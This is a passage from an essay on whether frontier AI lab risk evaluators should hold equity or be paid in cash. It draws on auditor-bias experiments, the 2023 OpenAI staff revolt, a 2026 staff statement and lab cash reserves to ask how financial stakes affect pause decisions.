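A lab could imitate this by paying for a warning only after an independent panel had confirmed the danger. But a pause can be the right decision even if the danger turns out not to exist. If the lab pauses to investigate whenever evaluators see a one-in-ten chance of a disaster, nine out of ten investigations will find nothing. Under this rule, evaluators would bear the financial loss from the pause in those nine cases.

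The SEC generally refuses to reward compliance officers and internal auditors for information they learned in their jobs, since their employers already pay them to find wrongdoing. It makes exceptions, such as when the person reported the problem inside the company at least 120 days earlier. Risk evaluators at an AI lab hold a similar position, so rewarding them for each danger they found would go against that principle. Compensating them for the loss on their own shares would not, provided the payment never exceeded the loss.

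## The case for leaving staff equity as it is

Cash pay, pause bonuses and insurance are all based on the assumption that people judge risk worse when a pause would cost them money. Some people doubt this, including staff who hold shares in the labs. They argue that a warning is more persuasive when the person giving it would also lose money, and that the prospect of this loss distorts judgement very little compared with other pressures.

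### Warnings that cost the speaker money

A costly signal is a statement that is more believable because the speaker loses something by making it. If an evaluator with $2.4 million in shares calls for a pause, colleagues can infer that the evaluator takes the danger seriously, since someone who only half believed in it would probably have kept quiet. An evaluator paid in cash can't give colleagues that evidence.

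The commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* who reported this objection also argued that colleagues who see evaluators as ordinary employees will feel some loyalty to them, and so will be more willing to respect a decision that costs the company a lot. Evaluators with a separate pay scheme might look like members of a rival "AI safety" tribe. The commenter favoured cash overall, but thought the case for ordinary equity would be pretty good if a lab could be sure that all its evaluators were honest and wholly altruistic.

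When warnings cost staff money, staff also give fewer of them, and some of the warnings they withhold are true. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab tests 100 models and 10 are dangerous. Evaluators who lose nothing by speaking raise an alarm about all 10 and about 30 of the safe ones, so a quarter of their alarms are right. Evaluators with shares hold back their more doubtful warnings and raise an alarm about 8 dangerous models and 8 safe ones. Half of their alarms are right, but they miss 2 dangerous models.

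Which group does more good depends on how the lab responds to alarms. If managers act only on alarms that are at least as likely to be right as wrong, they will ignore the cash-paid evaluators and stop eight dangerous models because of the shareholders' alarms. If managers investigate any alarm with at least a one-in-four chance of being right, the cash-paid evaluators' alarms will lead them to stop all 10 dangerous models, but also to carry out 30 unnecessary investigations.

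A lab that followed steps fixed in advance, as another commenter wanted, would not need its evaluators to be loyal or to give anything up, though the first commenter thought such steps were hard to get right. They work best when a test result is clear, since a model that passes an agreed threshold for dangerous ability triggers a pause whoever reports it. A costly signal is most useful when the result is ambiguous and managers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, but that is also when a financial stake can most easily distort that judgement. A lab could avoid this problem by recording each evaluator's past warnings and how they turned out, so that managers would know whom to believe without the evaluator giving anything up.

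### The expected cost of one warning

The $960,000 pause loss overstates what an evaluator risks by speaking up, because one warning rarely decides whether a lab pauses. If the illustrative employee's warning raises the chance of a pause by five percentage points, the expected loss is 5% of $960,000, or $48,000. The employee receives $1 million a year in salary and vesting, so that is about two and a half weeks' pay. Few people who thought a model might cause a disaster would stay silent to avoid that loss.

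A leader with the same holdings whose decision settles whether the lab pauses can move the chance of a pause from zero to one, so the expected loss is the full $960,000. Leaders also usually hold far more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that each co-founder holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $29 billion at the price on 3 December.

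| Person | Holdings | Loss if the price falls 40% | Added chance of a pause | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative evaluator | $2.4 million | $960,000 | 5 points | $48,000 |
| Evaluator with larger holdings | $10 million | $4 million | 5 points | $200,000 |
| Early employee | $100 million | $40 million | 5 points | $2 million |
| Leader with the illustrative holdings | $2.4 million | $960,000 | 100 points | $960,000 |
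| Anthropic co-founder, if the decision were theirs alone | $29 billion | $11.7 billion | 100 points | $11.7 billion |

The case for ignoring equity is therefore much stronger for junior evaluators than for executives. One argument for founders keeping their shares anyway is that the shares carry votes, and selling them would give influence to investors who may care less about safety. This argument is weaker at Anthropic, where a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the directors.

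The $48,000 figure is often too low even for ordinary staff. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 Anthropic employees had more than $10 million each after the listing, and that 600 early employees had more than $100 million. With a five-point effect and a 40% fall, the expected loss is 2% of a person's holdings. Someone with $100 million may hardly care about losing 2%, but that $2 million is twice the illustrative employee's yearly pay.

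The five points are also an assumption, and the real figure depends on how seriously the lab takes its evaluators. A warning costs the illustrative employee almost nothing at a lab that ignores its evaluators, but $480,000 at a lab where a clear finding raises the chance of a pause by 50 points. The financial pressure against warning is therefore greatest at the labs that take their evaluators most seriously.

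The calculation also weakens the argument about costly signals. If $48,000 is too little to sway an evaluator's judgement, it is also too little to prove much about their sincerity. Colleagues might still be impressed by the $960,000 that the evaluator would lose if the pause went ahead, but defenders of staff equity can't rely fully on both arguments.

### An Anthropic employee's defence

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains Carlsmith's decision in late 2025 to leave a grant-making foundation and help Anthropic write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. A commenter asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity, and argued that anyone in such a job should make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by concluding that further training was unsafe.

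An Anthropic employee who holds equity said it didn't affect their decisions much. They had perhaps never thought about their shares when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money. They added that someone motivated by the value of their equity would put far more effort into reducing the tax on it. The employee had pledged half of the equity to charity, but conceded that pledged money is still a source of bias.

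The employee thought that social and professional surroundings distort people's views far more than shares do. Even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco might easily matter ten times as much, so changing equity seemed strange when easier improvements were available. The employee acknowledged that other people might differ.

A commenter answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical and listed several sources of their own bias, such as having a secure, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings and enjoying being in the know. The employee maintained that equity was "a tiny tiny fraction" of the total.

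The tax argument is weak, because tax planning takes deliberate effort, and a person who neglects it can still lean towards a convenient reading of a test without noticing. The employee's observations about internal arguments are more relevant, though they mostly concern cases where the employee already knew which side to take. Someone in the same discussion suggested that anyone whose judgement equity could sway was wrong for the job. The reply was that AI risk is so hard to measure that it will seldom be obvious in a given case that human survival is at stake. When the stakes are unclear, even honourable people rationalise, which is why society generally prefers that powerful people not have extreme conflicts of interest.

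The employee may well be right that colleagues affect judgement more than shares do, but that is no reason to keep the shares. Another commenter concluded instead that staff should decline equity and also have a plan for resisting the views of the people around them. The employee's point is also hard to reconcile with the argument from loyalty, because the closeness that would make colleagues trust an evaluator is a large part of what the employee blamed for distorted judgement.

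Social pressure is also partly financial. An evaluator paid in cash loses no money by calling for a pause, but may cost each nearby colleague $960,000 and has to keep working with them. Paying only evaluators in cash would leave that pressure in place. Compensating all staff for a pause would relieve some of it, but would cost much more.

### Carlsmith's reasons for accepting equity

Carlsmith conceded more than the other employee, agreeing that the conflict of interest was real, especially for leaders, who have more equity and more influence. Carlsmith wrote that it could bias a safety evaluation without the evaluator noticing, or that the best choice for a shareholder could simply be bad for the world. Carlsmith had reason to take this seriously, having put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and written that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race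 on its own.

But Carlsmith described the sum as "enough that I don't turn it down casually". Carlsmith wanted to give some of it away, but also valued security, the freedom to choose future work and the ability to help family. Refusing equity would remove much of the conflict but not all of it, since someone on a cash salary may also avoid causing trouble to keep the job.

Carlsmith also separated the personal choice from the question of what labs should do. A lab could pay its safety staff in cash and keep their total pay level with everyone else's. If no lab does that, and people still expect safety staff to turn down their shares, the illustrative employee's yearly pay would drop from $1 million to $400,000. Carlsmith thought that paying safety staff much less would put off researchers who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money, a group that may include many of the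 strongest.

Carlsmith's account is a good argument against leaving the problem to individual conscience, but it doesn't count against a lab that replaces shares with cash of equal value. It mainly shows why a conscientious person might accept equity from an employer that offers no equivalent.

Carlsmith planned to accept the equity for now, keep discussing it with colleagues and friends, and sell it or give it up if the balance of pros and cons changed. That balance might change if Carlsmith understood the situation better or gained a more influential role, or if AI changed more generally. In the meantime, Carlsmith intended to live so that leaving Anthropic, or seeing its shares lose value, would be financially comfortable.

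Such a plan is weak because the person with the conflict decides when it has become too serious. Giving up equity also gets harder as more of it vests and its value grows, and the holder's influence may be growing at the same time. Writing down specific conditions in advance would help. For example, an employee could commit to selling all shares within 90 days of joining any group that votes on releases, as far as lock-ups and the timing of tender offers allowed.

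### Persuading colleagues and persuading outsiders

A commenter on Carlsmith's post thought the value of a costly signal depended on the audience. Inside a lab, everybody knows a pause would probably hurt the share price. An evaluator who asks colleagues to accept a loss on their equity, and can add that "it's not good for mine either", may well persuade them better than someone whose pay is safe.

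People outside the lab can't easily tell what is good for the company. To many of them, talk of human extinction sounds like advertising for a very powerful product, so they may assume that a shareholder who warns of danger expects to profit from the warning. The commenter had heard this view so often that they now thought it better for anyone addressing the public to have no visible financial stake.

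The public reaction in September 2026 supports the commenter. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own models were dangerous, people asked what the two companies had to gain, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Part of the likely answer was the money the labs and their investors could make from stock market listings. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Safety researchers can be just as suspicious. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Most of this distrust is directed at companies and chief executives, so it is only indirect evidence of how the public would treat a warning from an ordinary evaluator.

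Jacob Coxon is the clearest recent case of someone giving up equity to speak out. He resigned from Anthropic that month, two months before any of his shares would have vested. But Mills reported that Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, a previous employer, and a determined critic could point out that OpenAI might gain from Anthropic's troubles.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, put Coxon's resignation post at more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024. Coxon's lost equity probably explains little of the difference, because the post had already spread widely when Mills reported the loss. Lichtenberg put more weight on timing, since the public had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and warned that reach alone doesn't make a claim more credible.

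Several people still working at Anthropic backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If Hubinger and the others hold equity, as most staff do, outsiders heard the same warning from Coxon, who had little left to gain, and from insiders who could lose money. Nobody can tell from this episode whether Coxon or the insiders did more to convince people.

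If the commenter is right about audiences, a lab could let evaluators who report only to managers keep their shares and bar anyone who speaks to governments or the public from holding any. By the same reasoning, one participant in the discussion under Carlsmith's post cared more about Carlsmith declining equity than about the other employee doing so, because Carlsmith seemed more likely to end up in a role where visible independence mattered.

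The line between the two groups would be hard to maintain, because an evaluator whose managers ignore a warning may decide to make it public. By then it is too late to become independent by selling shares, since a lock-up may prevent the sale, and selling just before announcing a danger that investors don't know about would probably be insider trading. An online commenter on Anthropic's governance suggested a smaller step, in which one alignment researcher would report regularly to the company's trust, ideally as the trust's employee and without equity. The other evaluators could keep their shares and whatever standing the shares give them among colleagues.

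## Does equity change what staff say and do about stopping?

Defenders and critics of staff equity have mostly argued from their own experience of a lab or from general reasoning about human nature. Accounting and banking offer firmer evidence, although none of it involves halting a company's main work. Equity could bias how an evaluator reads a test result, discourage someone from reporting a danger they have recognised, make resigning more expensive, and influence who takes the job.

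### Auditors' judgement

Outside auditors have to judge a company's accounts impartially while hoping the company will hire their firm again. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, called the effect of this position "moral seduction" and argued that professionals are often unaware of how far it has compromised them. If so, an AI lab evaluator's sincere report that their shares don't influence them is weak evidence that they don't.

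Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for such a bias among 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor judged five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

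That gap is modest, at a little over a third of a standard deviation. If the roles made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than 4% of the time. No money depended on the answers, so a line about who had hired them was enough to shift the auditors' judgement. They also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form's title mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

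A second experiment by the same team complicates the case for cash pay. The researchers put 112 people in groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated over a company. Some agents were paid a flat $9, some earned more if their client did well, and some could receive up to $10 in "future business" if their client chose to give it. Each agent then privately estimated the company's value, with a reward for coming close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million.

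Sellers' agents gave an average estimate of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million, although both had a financial reason to be accurate. The agents' pay scheme made no significant difference to these private estimates. Even agents on a flat fee were biased, which suggests that an evaluator paid in cash might still favor the lab simply because they work for it. The agents also underestimated their own bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

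This null result doesn't rule out an effect of money. Only 56 participants were agents, about nine for each combination of role and pay, and they stood to gain a few dollars. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it can't show what a possible loss of $960,000 would do.

Pay changed what agents told their clients. Half of those on the flat fee endorsed the client's figure without changes, compared with 17% of those hoping for future business. Two-thirds of the revisions the second group suggested moved the figure further in the client's favour. At a lab, the nearest equivalent to future business is a new share grant that a manager can give or withhold.

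In a third experiment, every agent got $9, and some never met their clients. The agents who never met their clients were biased by $1.4 million on average and those who did by $3.5 million, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping evaluators at a distance from product teams might therefore help, though the evidence is thin.

### Experiments with real inspectors and lenders

Studies of people doing their normal work have found larger effects. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new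 rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from pay. Many of the old reports were probably dishonest, since readings clustered just below the limit. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people say under a conflict of interest than about what they believe. It suggests that a lab should combine cash pay with repeat tests by someone else.

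Bank lending comes closer to an evaluator's work. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) asked about 200 Indian loan officers to assess real past loan applications under different pay schemes. When the scheme rewarded approvals and penalised bad loans little, officers rated the same loans as less risky than when their pay depended on repayment. Money did appear to change the judgement of these experienced professionals. But the officers were rewarded directly for each approval, whereas a finding affects the value of an evaluator's shares only if it leads to a pause.

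### Directors who hold shares or options

In *Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?*, Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009) used experimental markets to compare three ways of paying audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its outside auditor. Participants without stock-based pay were the most objective. Those whose pay was tied to the wealth of current shareholders preferred aggressive reporting, which makes the company look better, and those whose pay was tied to the wealth of future shareholders preferred reporting that was too cautious.

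The bias thus followed whichever result paid better. This matters for pause payments because an evaluator who profits from bad news may find too much of it. This finding also supports the earlier warning about promising an evaluator shares at a price set on a later date.

The evidence from company records is similar, but less clear. Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson (2008), in *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements*, matched 153 companies that had to correct published accounts because of error or fraud with 153 that did not. Corrections were more common at companies that gave audit committee members short-term option grants, as the researchers had predicted, but also at those that gave long-term grants, which they had expected to make corrections less likely.

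The second result contradicts the common argument that slow-vesting equity gives people a reason to protect the company's long-term health. But a matched comparison cannot show that the options caused the errors. Fast-growing companies, for example, may be more likely both to pay directors in options and to make accounting mistakes.

Studies of executives conflict on whether equity is linked to misreporting. *CEOs on the Edge* (Zhang, Bartol and colleagues, 2008) found that chief executives were more likely to manipulate earnings if they held more options that were not worth exercising at the time, but also if they owned less stock. Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006) compared companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud with companies it had not, and found no consistent link between fraud and executives' equity.

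These results are a reason not to treat all equity alike. Shareholders lose money if a hidden problem later comes out, so owning shares can encourage honesty. Someone whose options are already worthless can't lose any more on them but could gain a lot from a gamble. Lab staff may hold both. Whether their shares reward caution also depends on how soon they expect to sell and whether they think an accident would happen before then.

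### Bankers before the 2008 crisis

The evidence on whether chief executives' pay contributed to the 2008 banking crisis is mixed. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compared chief executives' incentives at nearly 100 large banks in 2006 with how the banks' shares performed during the crisis. Banks whose chief executives' interests were closely aligned with shareholders' did no better than others, and by some measures did worse. Larger option awards and cash bonuses did not predict worse results. Most of the chief executives kept their shares and lost a great deal of money, which suggests that they misjudged the danger rather than knowingly taking excessive risks with other people's savings.

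Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that executives can do well even if their last shares become worthless. They calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion, though both banks collapsed in 2008. Lab staff who sell in every tender offer are in a similar position, since they keep the proceeds even if a later accident ruins the company.

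*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk departments, using measures such as the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Cautious banks may choose to build strong risk departments, so the departments may not have caused these results. The score also measured the risk officer's standing, not their shareholdings. Regulators who later separated control staff's pay from business results therefore had little direct evidence about how a risk officer's own equity affects their behavior.

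### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

The most dramatic conflict between staff's financial interests and a board's decision at an AI lab began when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), by the end of Monday 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the holdout directors resigned and reversed the decision. Altman returned after five days, and most of the old board left.

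Investors led by Thrive Capital were offering to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in a tender offer due to close in early December. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported that the money had not yet arrived and that the deal was almost certain to fall through without Altman. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, Thrive was going ahead with the deal on the assumption that it could bring Altman back. Staff could therefore expect to sell their shares if the revolt succeeded and to lose the sale if it failed. Shontell also understood that one of the investors had helped draft the letter.

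Some accounts from inside OpenAI suggest that staff acted partly for financial reasons. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that current and former employees told Business Insider they disliked the idea of moving to Microsoft partly because of what they would lose financially. Wccftech, describing the same interviews, reported that the threat to move was a bluff and that some people had felt pressure to sign the open letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also lists shares worth millions of dollars among the reasons most employees preferred a conventional start-up to the board's slower vision.

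Other signatories gave reasons that had nothing to do with shares. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter after helping to fire Altman. He testified in May 2026 that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified at the same trial that she had signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. The board had also failed to explain its decision clearly, which would have angered many employees whether or not they held shares.

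We can't separate these motives using the letter alone, because 97% of the staff signed it. If money had been decisive, people with large holdings should have signed more often than recent hires with little to sell, but 23 holdouts are too few for a useful comparison. The order in which people signed might be more useful. More than 500 had signed by Monday morning, and the rest joined as the list grew. If the biggest shareholders signed first, equity may have started the revolt, with social pressure leading others to join.

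The dispute was also not about a pause. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than on any single cause. Staff who revolted over an unexplained firing might have accepted a halt to training if the board had shown them a frightening test result. But a pause would threaten the same kind of share sale, and the revolt showed that staff could reverse a lab board's decision within a week.

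### The July 2026 statement

Staff seemed to take the opposite side in July 2026, when well over a thousand employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on 28 July, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Some had a lot to lose in a slowdown, including Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, whose stake was worth more than $10 million, as Achiam had confirmed in court that May (The American Bazaar, 2026).

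Signing required little sacrifice from them, however, because *Pacing the Frontier* did not call for any lab to stop. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause. Signatories at OpenAI and Anthropic were also agreeing with their employers, since both companies endorsed the statement, as thezvi noted. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios.

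Some critics suspected a financial motive for signing. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported the complaint that leading labs wanted regulation to change the rules once they felt their lead slipping. On that theory, equity would make staff more willing to sign, because an industry-wide slowdown that froze the current ranking could be worth a lot to the companies at the top.

Comparing labs also gives little support to the idea that equity keeps staff quiet. About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with at most about 8% at OpenAI, which already had some 4,000 employees in 2025, and about 0.1% of Google's roughly 190,000. Anthropic's employees own far more equity per head than most, and their company depends almost entirely on its models. Google has many other businesses, so a pause would cost its shareholding staff much less, yet they signed least often, though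 most of them don't work on frontier models. Anthropic's safety-minded hiring probably explains more of the difference than pay does. If equity does discourage staff from signing this kind of statement, the effect must be small enough for culture to outweigh it.

About a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) stayed anonymous to the public even though the two biggest employers approved. They may have feared harassment, visa trouble or the disapproval of colleagues. Paying staff in cash instead of equity would not remove any of these worries.

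### Speaking up and resigning

Equity can keep staff from speaking out even if it doesn't change their views. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and dropped the terms after the report. In June, Kokotajlo helped organise a public letter in which eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns.

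This is the clearest evidence that a lab's equity has discouraged open criticism, but the problem came from the contract rather than from the shares alone. An employee with a cash bonus that the company could reclaim would have faced the same choice. A lab can fix the problem at almost no cost by guaranteeing in writing that people keep their vested shares whatever they say.

Unvested shares make it expensive to resign, whereas vested shares that a person can sell provide money to live on without a salary. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows both effects. He left after four months, although new staff there must stay for six before any shares vest, as he told Mills. He still had his OpenAI equity.

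Coxon's grant is not public, but the illustrative grant shows why the departure date matters. An employee with $2.4 million of shares vesting over four years would forfeit $200,000 by leaving after four months, but would receive $300,000 by staying two more. Coxon accepted a loss of this kind to leave at once, so unvested equity doesn't keep everyone from leaving. His OpenAI shares may have made the loss easier to bear.

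One resignation doesn't show how many people stayed. Coxon had signed *Pacing the Frontier* along with 532 other people at Anthropic, and nobody has published how many of them considered quitting but decided to wait for their shares. Mills noted that earlier safety resignations, particularly from Google, came after years of work and presumably after the researchers' stock had vested. Equity may have delayed those departures, or the researchers may simply have taken years to lose faith in their employer.

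Staff can also speak up without leaving, as Evan Hubinger and others did when they backed Coxon. One of them, the Anthropic team leader Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Senior employees usually own the most shares, so if Marks is right, large holdings don't prevent people from believing that their work is dangerous or from admitting it. But worrying about AI in general is different from judging that a particular model should not be released next month, because holding back that model would lose shareholders money.

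### Who takes the job

Equity may also influence who works at a lab, because people who expect a pause should value its shares less. Suppose a pause would cut the share price by 40%. A candidate who puts the chance of a pause at 5% would value the illustrative grant at about $2.35 million, while one who puts it at 50% would value it at $1.92 million, or 18% less. A lab that attracts staff mainly through pay would lose some candidates who expect a pause to employers who offer cash.

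Before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk a proposal to give researchers a financial upside "uncorrelated to what they build", in the form of shares in the start-up investor Y Combinator. This was meant to remove some of the conflict (*Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, 2026, a list of documents from Musk's lawsuit). Under that arrangement, a pause would have cost the researchers almost nothing.

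The evidence that equity has changed who works at AI labs is weak. Campbell told the trial that about half of her team left when OpenAI dissolved its long-term safety groups in 2024. According to Piedmont Exedra, she left because she saw no role there that would let her do the work she wanted, and she did not cite pay as a reason. Departures like these can leave a lab with less worried staff even if owning shares affects nobody's judgement. Anthropic attracts many people who think AI could kill everyone, and it pays them largely in shares.

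### Whose stake bears on the decision

The best experiments studied people who resemble evaluators, but evaluators rarely decide whether a lab pauses. Their equity matters mainly when a result is ambiguous and decision-makers rely on their interpretation. If the auditor experiment carried over exactly, evaluators who felt they were working for the lab would pass 29 of every 100 models, compared with 21 for more independent evaluators. Those eight extra approvals could be serious if one of the models were dangerous, though a second review by outsiders might catch some of them.

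Staff equity matters because staff can leave. In 2023, three of the four directors who fired Altman were outsiders with no shares in OpenAI, which is probably as financially neutral as a board can get. Their decision still did not hold, because hundreds of employees who did own shares threatened to leave. If money drove the revolt, a lab would need a payment that covers most of its staff, which would cost billions. If staff were angry because the board had not explained its decision, the board would do better to prepare a convincing explanation.

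Founders and chief executives have the most direct influence over whether a lab pauses, especially if they control the votes. Huxiu reported that Mark Zuckerberg published an argument against centralised regulation and talk of AI doom on the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. Meta's chief scientist had signed it, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so the scientist's pay could hardly affect whether Meta pauses. Zuckerberg's shares might, though his opposition to regulation could still be sincere.

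The evidence from other fields is least helpful for people this powerful. The bank studies compare leaders who held more equity with leaders who held less, but nearly all of them held a lot. Research on golden parachutes shows that executives respond to payments tied to one large decision, but it concerns takeovers, which are easier to observe than decisions not to pause. The small bias found in auditors doesn't show that a founder with $29 billion at stake has a small one too.

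### Data that would settle the question

No public survey appears to have asked lab staff both what they think of a pause and how much equity they hold. The best-known polls, by the research group AI Impacts, ask machine learning researchers about the risk of extinction. A useful survey would be anonymous and would record each person's vested and unvested holdings in broad bands. It should ask separately about a pause at the respondent's own lab and one across the industry, since a pause at their lab alone would threaten their shares more.

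The survey could also test the pay designs. A random half of respondents would read that the lab would cover any loss on their shares, and the other half would read nothing about compensation. If support for a pause were the same in both groups, pause bonuses would probably do little to change opinion. People may not behave as they say they would, but the comparison would at least be better than guessing at their motives.

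The best test of whether equity affects judgement is to give evaluators with and without shares the same evidence. A lab could take old test files, remove the model names and ask each person whether the model should be released. If each person read only five files, the test would need about 115 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one among the auditors. Most labs don't have that many dedicated safety staff.

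The test would be practical if each evaluator judged more files. The auditors gave only five yes-or-no answers each, so luck accounts for most of the spread in their scores. With 40 files per evaluator, roughly 35 people in each group would be enough. Several labs could pool their results, and outside evaluators who own no shares could make up the comparison group.

Comparing existing staff who hold shares with those who don't would be misleading, because people who turn down shares probably differ from those who accept them. A lab could avoid this by finding new evaluators willing to take either cash or shares of equal value, then using a lottery to decide which each person gets. It could also study how evaluators respond to changes in wealth they did not choose. For example, Anthropic's share price fell 36% within days of the company's listing and then recovered, so the same evaluators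 had much smaller stakes in one week than in another. The change was brief, so only a strong effect would be visible.

Personnel records could show whether equity keeps worried staff from resigning. If it does, departures from safety teams should cluster just after vesting dates and tender offers, and public criticism should follow soon afterwards. OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and dropped it that December, so researchers could compare people hired shortly before and after each change. Only the labs have these records, and an outside researcher would need their permission or a regulator's order to see them.

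## Could a paused lab keep its promise to pay?

Continued pay, pause bonuses and buybacks remove an employee's financial stake only if the employee expects the money to arrive. Suppose a lab promises the illustrative employee $960,000 to cover the pause loss, and the employee puts the chance of getting it at 70%. The promise is then worth $672,000 on average, which leaves an expected loss of $288,000. The lab could make up for the doubt by promising $1.37 million, but an employee who received that sum would profit from the pause by about $411,000. A better solution is to make the original promise more believable, which depends on how much money the lab would have during a pause and how easily it could back out.

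### What the labs hold

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Parekh's reading of its prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $122 billion. The November listing raised about $91.6 billion, and a private sale of shares to seven business partners raised another $26 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Added to Parekh's figure, these bring the total to about $249 billion, before fees and whatever the company has spent or earned since June.

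OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to *OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？* (慢富生活, 2026), a Chinese-language article relaying the news agency Cailian Press. An AI system wrote the article from public reports, so the figure is somewhat uncertain.

A lab with 4,000 staff in the illustrative employee's position would pay $1.6 billion a year in salaries. The top-up would add $3.84 billion, and the buyback would instead add $9.6 billion.

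| Promise to 4,000 staff, one-year pause | Cost | Share of Anthropic's cash | Share of OpenAI's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $1.6 billion | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Salaries and top-up | $5.44 billion | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Salaries and buyback | $11.2 billion | 4.5% | 11.2% |

Both labs could afford any of these if they had no other bills. But Anthropic's real staff hold far more equity than the illustrative employee. Covering a 40% fall in their $232 billion of equity would take $93 billion, or 37% of the company's cash after the listing. Buying back all of the equity would take 93% of that cash.

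A lab short of cash could pay in new shares instead. If Anthropic's value fell 40% from its $1.5 trillion listing valuation, to about $900 billion, it would have to issue shares worth about 10% of the company to cover the $93 billion. Nasdaq generally requires shareholders to approve a new or much larger share plan for staff, so Anthropic would need that approval before a pause. OpenAI staff would receive more shares that they could not readily sell.

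### A pause at Anthropic

In a training-only pause, Anthropic would keep its income and might save money. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026. Tully's quarterly figures fit better if $9.7 billion was the whole computing bill, which would leave about $7.3 billion for research. Either way, research took most of it. If Anthropic could cancel 30% of that research computing, it would save between $4 billion and $6 billion a year, more than the top-up for 4,000 staff would cost.

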